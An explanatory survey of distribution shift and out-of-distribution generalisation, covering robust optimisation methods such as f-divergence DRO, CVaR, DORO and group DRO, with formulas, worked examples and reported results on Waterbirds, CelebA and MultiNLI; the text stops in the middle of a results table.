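# Robust optimisation and generative models as tools for out-of-distribution generalisation

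## What distribution shift is and how the two tools respond to it

Distribution shift occurs when the data a machine-learning model makes predictions about differ statistically from the data it was trained on. The new data are then out-of-distribution (OOD). Accuracy often drops under such a shift, sometimes below chance. Two families of methods try to prevent this. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the distribution in a chosen set on which it performs worst. Generative modelling starts with a model of the data themselves, which can produce new examples, act as a classifier or supply the hard distributions that robust training needs.

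*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced Waterbirds, a common test dataset made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land, so a model that gets all 56 wrong loses only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. It can score well by using the background and largely ignoring the bird. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a similar example, in which cows stand on pasture, camels stand on sand, and a model labels any animal on green grass a cow.

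Large pretrained models have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested the large vision-language models of mid-2025 on questions built around spurious correlations, and the best model answered 37.9% correctly.

### Why a low average loss is not enough

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training set:

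$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of examples, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $\ell$ the loss, which grows with the prediction error. The average over the sample approximates the expected loss under $P$, the distribution that produced the sample, and the formula involves no other distribution.

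The problem is easier to see when the data is split into groups, which are subsets defined in advance, usually by label and one other attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Let $L_g$ be the average loss on group $g$, $\alpha_g$ the group's share of the training data and $\beta_g$ its share of the data in deployment. ERM minimises $\sum_g \alpha_g L_g$, but the average loss in deployment is $\sum_g \beta_g L_g$. If waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, a loss of 1 on them adds only 0.012 to the training objective. If they make up half of the data in deployment, the same loss adds 0.5 to the average loss there.

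The support of the training distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. The problem is worse outside this region because no training examples come from there. The objective therefore has no term for these inputs, and the model's behaviour on them depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much distribution shift can reduce accuracy. Shape determines the label, and colour agrees with the label in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. ERM reached about 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the test data, while a predictor that used only shape scored near 85% on both. Someone with only the training data would have chosen the ERM model, because it was about 14 points more accurate there.

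### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors into $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ describes how the label depends on it. Four kinds of shift matter for what follows. Their definitions follow the formulas in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), with $q$ denoting the distribution the model meets in use.

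- In a covariate shift the inputs change and the relation of label to input stays the same, so that $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ becomes $q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. An example is a model that predicts income from census answers, learns mostly from Californians under 25, and then serves mostly older ones.
- In a Y|X shift the relation itself changes, and $p(y\mid x)$ becomes $q(y\mid x)$. Move the same income model from California to Puerto Rico, and the same job and schooling go with a different income.
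- In a change of group proportions the data remain a mixture of the same groups, but the weights $\alpha_g$ become $\beta_g$. A photo collection with nearly all its cows on grass gives way to one with many cows on beaches.
- An unseen domain is a source of data absent from training. A wildlife camera in a new forest brings its own light, angle and vegetation.

Real cases mix these kinds of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, includes satellite images on which a model must perform well both in years later than those it trained on and in regions with few training images.

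Under a covariate shift, a single model may do well on both the source and target distributions, but a Y|X shift can make this impossible. In the extreme case, where every label in a two-class problem flips, each gain on one distribution is a loss on the other, and no training method that sees only the source can help. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined tabular census and traffic data and found 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Y|X shifts accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of these pairs (the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%). They attribute this to tables leaving out things that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions. They expect strong Y|X shifts to be rarer in vision, because an image usually contains most of what is needed to label it.

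### Training for the worst distribution

DRO changes the objective:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

The innermost part, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$, is the model's expected loss on examples drawn from the distribution $Q$. The ambiguity set, or uncertainty set, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions against which the modeller wants protection. The supremum, which can usually be read as a maximum, is the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set produces. Minimising over the available models $\Theta$ then gives the one whose highest expected loss is lowest.

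The following invented numbers illustrate how DRO differs from ERM. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.05 on common images and 0.60 on waterbirds on land, while model B has losses of 0.10 and 0.15. If waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, the average loss is 0.057 for A and 0.101 for B, so ERM selects A. If the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the two groups, the worst mixture for either model consists entirely of waterbirds on land. DRO therefore selects B, whose worst-case loss is 0.15, compared with 0.60 for A. However, B has a higher loss on the common images, which make up nearly all of the training data.

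DRO's behaviour depends on which distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ contains. DRO reduces to ERM if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, but minimises the loss on the single worst input, however implausible, if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad sets can produce overly pessimistic models, optimised for distributions that won't occur in practice. Practical choices lie in between, such as all distributions within a certain statistical distance of the training data, or all mixtures of known groups.

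Planning for the worst case is older than machine learning. Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from mid-twentieth-century decision theory, tells the decision-maker to choose the action whose worst outcome is best. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and guarded against every parameter value in a set, an approach that can be too cautious for practical use. DRO keeps probabilities and guards against the worst distribution in a set.

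Early ambiguity sets contained all distributions with given moments, such as a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets included implausible ones. From about 2013, researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data, and the modeller can shrink these sets as more data arrive. DRO also drew interest in machine learning because, as Kuhn and colleagues describe, several popular regularisers (penalties that keep a model from fitting its training set too closely) are forms of DRO.

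### What generative models add

Reweighting the training data can give more weight to the 56 waterbirds on land, but it cannot add new examples. If the expected shift lies outside the support of the training data, examples or knowledge must come from elsewhere, and a generative model is one way to provide them. A generative model learns a distribution over the data, either $p(x)$ or, for each label, $p(x\mid y)$, whereas the usual discriminative classifier learns only $p(y\mid x)$.

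A variational autoencoder, one of three recurring designs for generative models, has two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes the codes towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so decoding a random draw from that distribution gives a plausible new image.

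A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the random noise added in varying amounts to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. A class label or a written description can steer the process.

An autoregressive model, the design behind most large language models, treats each piece of data as a sequence and learns to predict every element from the ones before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole sequence:

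$$p(x)=\prod_{t} p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Variational autoencoders and diffusion models usually give only a bound on this probability or an estimate of it, which matters when the model is used for classification.

Researchers use generative models against distribution shift in three ways. The first is to make training data, such as more images of waterbirds on land. The second is to classify. By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$, so one can compute how probable the input is under each label, multiply by how common the label is, and choose the label with the highest result. The third is to represent the worst distribution in DRO. The modeller lets $Q$ range over the distributions a generator can produce, instead of defining $\mathcal{Q}$ by a formula, and searches for the generator settings on which the classifier does worst.

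A generator trained on Waterbirds alone has the same 56 images to learn from, so any gain has to come from training it on broader data or from structure that its designer builds in.

### Measuring success

Average accuracy hides failures on small groups, so much of this literature reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. But this measure can miss other failures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision for a label is the share of a model's predictions of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across labels. In medical diagnosis, this could mean catching more of the sick in every group while raising more false alarms.

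Where the shift comes from a new dataset, with no groups in view, the difficulty is that better models tend to do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate it with two models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, the other from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Their remedy is effective robustness:

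$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are accuracy on the standard and the shifted test set, and $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy expected from a model's standard accuracy. They estimated $\beta$ by fitting a trend line to models without special robustness training. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, and a useful method should lift it above the line.

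The measure is only as reliable as the line relating standard accuracy to OOD accuracy. In the tabular data that Liu and colleagues studied, standard accuracy explained 84% of the variation in OOD accuracy for the covariate shift from younger to older Californians, but only 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that two families of image models fell on separate lines. Even a line that fits well can mislead. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that such a line can result from pooling unlike examples. They found that in some subsets, which at times made up over half of the OOD test set, models with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

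The outcome of many comparisons depends on which data is used to choose the methods' hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared choosing them on held-out data from the training domains with choosing them on data from the test domain, which a user facing a new domain would not have. They tested ERM and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain, on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour has a different link to the label in each domain. With test-domain data for tuning, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With training-domain data, that advantage disappeared, and invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%.

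Some substitutes for that information work better than others. When Yang and colleagues had no group labels, picking the model with the best overall accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the ideal choice, averaged over six datasets. Picking by accuracy on the worst class, which needs only the ordinary labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Substitutes seem to work less well for unseen domains. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed a rule that favours settings with high and even accuracy across left-out training domains, and fixed it before testing it on 14 new target domains. The rule beat ordinary validation on five and lost on nine, with an average gain of 0.1 points and an interval from −0.7 to +1.0.

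Besides Waterbirds, three datasets are used often. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and the usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, though only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The WILDS version of Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model must detect tumour in patches from a hospital absent from its training data. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic, and it must do so equally well for comments that mention any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or Black.

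Every robust optimisation or generative method requires some knowledge of which unseen distributions to prepare a model for, but the methods differ in which distributions they cover and who supplies that knowledge. In CelebA, the person who labels the groups has already specified which shift to guard against, whereas someone training a tumour detector for a new hospital may not know how that hospital stains its slides.

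## Robust optimisation over reweighted training data

One common ambiguity set contains every distribution made by reweighting the training examples, provided the weights stay close enough to equal. The learner minimises the loss under the worst such weighting, which shifts weight towards the examples with high loss. This form of DRO needs neither group labels nor data from the new environment. However, the best-known negative theorem about DRO shows that in classification this method tends to have the same optimal classifier as ordinary training.

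### How far the adversary may go

Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the adversary's distribution, and $r=dQ/dP$ the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight of an example. An f-divergence measures the distance between the two by averaging a convex function of this factor:

$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)],\qquad f(1)=0$$

Equal weights give a divergence of zero. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho$, where the radius $\rho$ is the adversary's budget. Three versions are common:

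- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$.
- The chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$. Some authors leave out the half, which only rescales $\rho$.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ sets a cap, so that no example's weight grows by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. The worst case is then the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. CVaR is a limiting case of a family of divergences.

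In all three, $Q$ must give zero probability wherever $P$ does. In practice $P$ is the training sample itself, so the adversary can only reweight the examples already in it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason such sets often provide weak robustness. Wasserstein balls, covered later, also let the adversary alter the examples themselves.

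Searching over one weight per example at every training step sounds expensive, but duality replaces the search with a minimisation over one or two numbers:

$$\sup_{D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta\Big\}$$

Here $f^*(s)=\sup_t\{st-f(t)\}$ is the conjugate of $f$. The right-hand side contains only an average over the training data, so gradient methods can handle it. With $(u)_+$ for the larger of $u$ and 0, the special cases are:

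$$\text{KL:}\quad \inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]+\lambda\rho\big\}$$

$$\text{chi-square:}\quad \inf_{\eta}\big\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}+\eta\big\}$$

$$\text{CVaR:}\quad \inf_{\eta}\big\{\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]+\eta\big\}$$

In the chi-square and CVaR formulas, examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing to the average. Under KL, every example keeps some weight, proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. Many implementations fix $\lambda$ in advance, which penalises divergence from the training distribution instead of setting a hard limit on it.

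If eight of ten training examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have a loss of 2.0, then at temperature 1 each easy example gets a weight proportional to $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$ and each hard one a weight proportional to $e^{2}\approx7.39$. The two hard examples together receive $14.78/(14.78+8.84)$, or about 63% of the weight.

| Objective | Weight on the two hard examples | Expected loss |
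|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20% | 0.48 |
| Chi-square, $\rho=0.25$ | 48% | 1.02 |
| KL penalty, temperature 1 | 63% | 1.29 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 100% | 2.00 |

### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the main case for these sets. A developer may not know which groups a model performs badly on, such as speakers with an unusual accent, but CVaR offers a guarantee without that knowledge. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, moving all the weight onto it multiplies each member's weight by at most $1/\alpha$, so the ambiguity set includes this reweighting. A model with a CVaR of 0.3 at the 10% level therefore has an average loss of at most 0.3 on every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, even if nobody has identified that group.

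They also work out a case in which the data come from several populations with different means and the task is to estimate a single centre. ERM returns the average of the means, weighted by population size. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the CVaR estimate approaches the point that minimises the distance to the furthest mean. Someone who knew which population each example came from and wanted to protect the worst-served population would choose the same point.

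They tested the idea on images by replacing between 0% and 10% of a training set of handwritten digits with typed ones, without marking which were which, and comparing ERM with chi-square DRO. When 10% of the training digits were typed, DRO reduced error on typed test digits from ERM's 2.1% to 0.61%. At 1%, it reduced overall error on typed digits less, from 6.01% to 5.18%, but error on the typed 9, a hard case, fell from 10.73% to 5.81%. Error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 points. With no typed digits in training, DRO had little to reweight. Error on typed digits fell only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and on typed 6s it rose from 35.63% to 38.39%.

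A second experiment, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret. Accuracy here means how often the right breed was among the model's five best guesses. DRO raised accuracy on each model's hardest breed from 3% to 17%, but it also raised overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. Training for the worst case shouldn't improve the average, and Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO was acting as a regulariser.

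Protection against larger shifts also takes more data, because the worst case depends on rare high losses and a small sample contains few of them. For divergences whose $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks like $n^{-1/\max(2,k_*)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, with $k_*=k/(k-1)$. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Halving the gap takes about four times as much data for chi-square, where $k=2$, and about eight times as much for $k=1.5$, which allows more extreme reweighting.

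### Why classification undoes the protection

The guarantee above applies to the training loss, but a classifier's users usually care about its error rate, the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for this loss, minimising the worst case over an f-divergence set amounts to minimising the ordinary error rate.

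Suppose a classifier has error rate $e$. The adversary sees only two loss values. Since $f$ is convex, evening out the weights among the wrong answers, and separately among the right ones, never raises the divergence and leaves the expected loss unchanged. One factor $r_1$ for all wrong answers and one factor $r_0$ for all right ones are therefore enough, and the adversary's problem becomes:

$$\max_{r_0,r_1\ge0}\ e\,r_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0=1,\quad e f(r_1)+(1-e)f(r_0)\le\rho$$

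The classifier affects this problem only through $e$. Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case risk rises strictly with $e$ until it reaches 1, when all the weight is on mistakes. So if the lowest achievable worst-case risk is below 1, the classifier that achieves it also has the lowest ordinary risk. For CVaR, the worst-case risk is $\min\{1,e/\alpha\}$.

In a hypothetical example, classifier A misclassifies every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data and no one else, while classifier B misclassifies 6% of each group. With a chi-square set of radius 0.25, the worst-case risk is about 0.20 for A and 0.23 for B, so DRO selects A even though it fails the minority completely. The adversary can upweight any misclassified example, whichever group it comes from, and A has fewer of them. For the same reason, choosing hyperparameters by this worst-case error gives the same result as choosing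 them by ordinary accuracy.

Training uses a smooth surrogate for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, and for surrogates the result needs stronger conditions. DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution if the model can represent any function, the true training distribution is available, $f$ is differentiable and the surrogate is one of the common kinds. For finite data and a limited model, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result that applies to models with a single real-valued output, which covers binary classification. Any solution that DRO training converges to is also a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. Under mild conditions, which always hold for KL, minimising that steeper loss with unlimited data and an unrestricted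 model would still give the best classifier for the training distribution.

The 0-1 theorem is exact, but the surrogate results leave room for DRO to help. A limited model trained with a steeper loss can learn a different decision boundary, and the digit experiment suggests the difference is sometimes useful. That experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because it measured error on one group, while the theorem concerns the worst distribution in the set. Still, a lower robust loss in training is poor evidence of better predictions. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports an example from structured prediction, where a model must output several linked labels. Standard DRO lowered the average loss across groups relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by 2.11 points on the main codes and 1.35 on the sub-codes.

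### Restricting the adversary to groups

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. Their remedy is a structured ambiguity set. The user sorts the training data into categories $z$, and the adversary may change how common each category is but not the data within it, so that $q(x,y\mid z)=p(x,y\mid z)$. The categories might be class labels, subtypes of a disease, or the times and places of data collection. For a chi-square set with a small enough radius, the worst-case risk becomes

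$$R+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary risk and $R_z$ the risk in category $z$. The second term measures how unevenly the errors fall. In the example above, with the minority as one category, A still scores 0.20 but B now scores 0.06, and DRO chooses B.

They compared ERM, unstructured DRO and structured DRO in twelve settings, using linear models and a KL set. Unstructured DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve. Structured DRO had a lower structured worst-case error than ERM in eleven and practically tied in the other. On a letter-recognition task with shifting class proportions, the structured worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for unstructured DRO and 22.5% for structured DRO, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% under ERM to 19.3% under structured DRO. The lower worst-case error is expected, because structured DRO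 optimises the quantity that the test measures. Structured DRO also requires the user to guess the right categories, and the main attraction of unstructured DRO is that it needs no such guess. Group DRO applies a similar restriction to deep networks.

Another way around the problem is to keep the unstructured set and make the classifier random. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give an example with five models, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five are right on every example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at the 10% level, because it is wrong on every example in its worst tenth. Choosing one of the five at random for each prediction lowers the CVaR to 0.2 and keeps average accuracy at 90%. Their boosting algorithm, which trains such an ensemble, had lower tail loss than ERM on four datasets. The paper acknowledges a drawback of random decisions,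 which is that a rejected credit applicant could keep reapplying until accepted.

### When the model fits every example

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that, under mild conditions, any solution of a DRO problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the distributions in the set. DRO can therefore be seen as a way to find good weights for the training data. But a large network can reach near-zero loss on every training example, and its loss is then near zero under every weighting. They point out that the choice among the many models that fit the data then depends on regularisation.

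Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, make this precise for any method that repeatedly minimises a weighted average of training losses, even if the weights change during training. The argument is easiest for a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples, and linearly independent inputs. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and exactly one total combination, added to the starting parameters, fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same parameters, although the weights affect the steps taken to get there. In a small test on six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

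Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks and show that a penalty on the size of the parameters helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The proofs assume training to convergence, and networks of ordinary width may behave differently. Stopping training early can preserve an advantage for DRO on some tasks. Since the training examples and the starting point determine where training ends, they recommend gathering more data or pretraining on large datasets.

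### Mislabelled examples and other outliers

An example can have a high loss because it belongs to a neglected group or because its label is wrong, and an adversary that reweights examples by loss alone will raise its weight in both cases. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square DRO both had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between passes through the data. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples were gone. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data.

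That step alone doesn't show that the removed examples were faulty, since some may have been correct but difficult, as *Contextures* (2025) points out when it describes the experiment. The researchers got better evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which barely affected ERM but made both DRO methods inaccurate and unstable again.

Distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data is contaminated. In each batch, it ignores the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest loss and computes the CVaR or chi-square risk on the rest. An ignored example can be used in a later batch if its loss falls. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

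| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on the corresponding DRO method every time, though the gain for chi-square on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also recovered much of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost on CelebA, where ERM averaged 95.0%, CVaR 82.8% and CVaR with DORO 92.9%. Training was also steadier, as the standard deviation of average accuracy from one pass to the next fell from 11.5 points to 4.0.

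These results depend on group labels, which the method was supposed to do without. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model, and they describe selection without them as very hard. The best settings also don't match the theory closely. The smallest CelebA group in their tests makes up about 0.8% of the data, but worst-group accuracy peaked with $\alpha$ near 25%. The best $\epsilon$ was about 0.5%, not far below that group's share, so a slightly larger value could discard the people the method is meant to protect. Worst-group accuracy did fall once $\epsilon$ grew too large.

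Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how serious the problem is. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) added 30% label noise to Waterbirds and saw the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fall from 90.6% to 52.2%. Its own method, which chooses weights by matching each class to a reference instead of using losses, held up better. But *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 10% and 20% label noise, ensembles trained with extra weight on high-loss examples did better than those trained with extra weight on random examples. The paper explains that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, whereas examples from a neglected group have consistently high ones. That may be true at moderate noise levels on CIFAR-10, but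 the COMPAS result shows that 20% noise can do damage on other data.

### Less pessimistic sets

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to restrict the adversary to less harmful choices. DORO combines optimism with pessimism by discarding a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data in the most favourable way and then choosing the worst reweighting of what remains. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) places DRO alongside distributionally favourable optimisation, which trains for the best distribution in the set, and probabilistically robust learning, which requires robustness to most perturbations instead of all.

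*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) uses KL divergence to reduce the influence of outliers. A Wasserstein ball around contaminated data must be large to include the clean distribution, because its radius reflects how far the outliers would have to move. The KL divergence can be small even when the outliers are extreme. If 5% of the examples are outliers, deleting them gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the contaminated data is only $\log(1/0.95)\approx0.05$. The paper therefore adds a KL-based penalty to a Wasserstein set, so that the set can include the clean distribution without a large radius.

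Researchers have also begun to prove guarantees for contaminated data, so far mostly in simple settings. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) begins a formal study of DRO with outliers in the training set, and gives error bounds and polynomial-time algorithms. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) allow arbitrary label noise and changing group weights, and prove that an efficient algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best solution. Their model is a single neuron, much simpler than the networks in the experiments above.

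*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the ambiguity set by limiting how much the adversary can change the expected loss of the available decisions, instead of using a general distance between distributions. Its framework covers data with outliers, and under suitable conditions the set's radius can shrink at roughly $N^{-1/2}$ for $N$ examples, regardless of the data's dimension.

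All of these methods still require the user to decide how large a shift to prepare for. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds that help set the radius when the user partly knows what the shift will be. It also compares DRO with robust satisficing, in which the user sets an acceptable loss and the method limits how quickly the loss can exceed it as the distribution moves away from the training data. Robust satisficing can be the better choice when the user knows the direction of the shift but little about its size.

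## Group DRO on birds, faces and sentence pairs

Group DRO lets the adversary reweight only groups labelled in advance, much like the structured sets of Hu and colleagues. It does not limit how far the weights can shift, so its ambiguity set includes even a distribution in which every image shows a waterbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues applied the method to networks large enough to fit every training example. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are common in the contradictions, so a model can often guess the label without comparing the sentences. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, give six groups. In the smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 training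 pairs, the second sentence follows from the first despite containing a negation word.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ the share of that group in the adversary's mixture. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so the loss on any mixture satisfies

$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g L_g(\theta)\,\sum_g q_g\ =\ \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

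The adversary reaches this upper limit by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a comparison of a few numbers, and group DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

If a model's expected loss is at most 0.2 on every group, it is also at most 0.2 on every mixture of those groups, so the developer doesn't need to know their proportions in deployment. The guarantee doesn't cover changes within a group, such as new species of waterbird.

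### The training algorithm

One could compute the loss of each group at every step and train only on the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for each group, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
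2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights react.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model by $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the loss is 1.5 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on each of the other groups. If the losses stayed the same while the algorithm drew 20 examples from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land would grow by a factor of $e^{3}\approx20.1$ and each of the others by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$. After rescaling, waterbirds on land would have about 85% of the weight. In real training, the loss on waterbirds on land would fall as the model learned from them, and their weight would stop growing.

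For convex losses, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their losses are non-convex. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

### Why the default settings fail

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. When they trained the models to convergence with default regularisation, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

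| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
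| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
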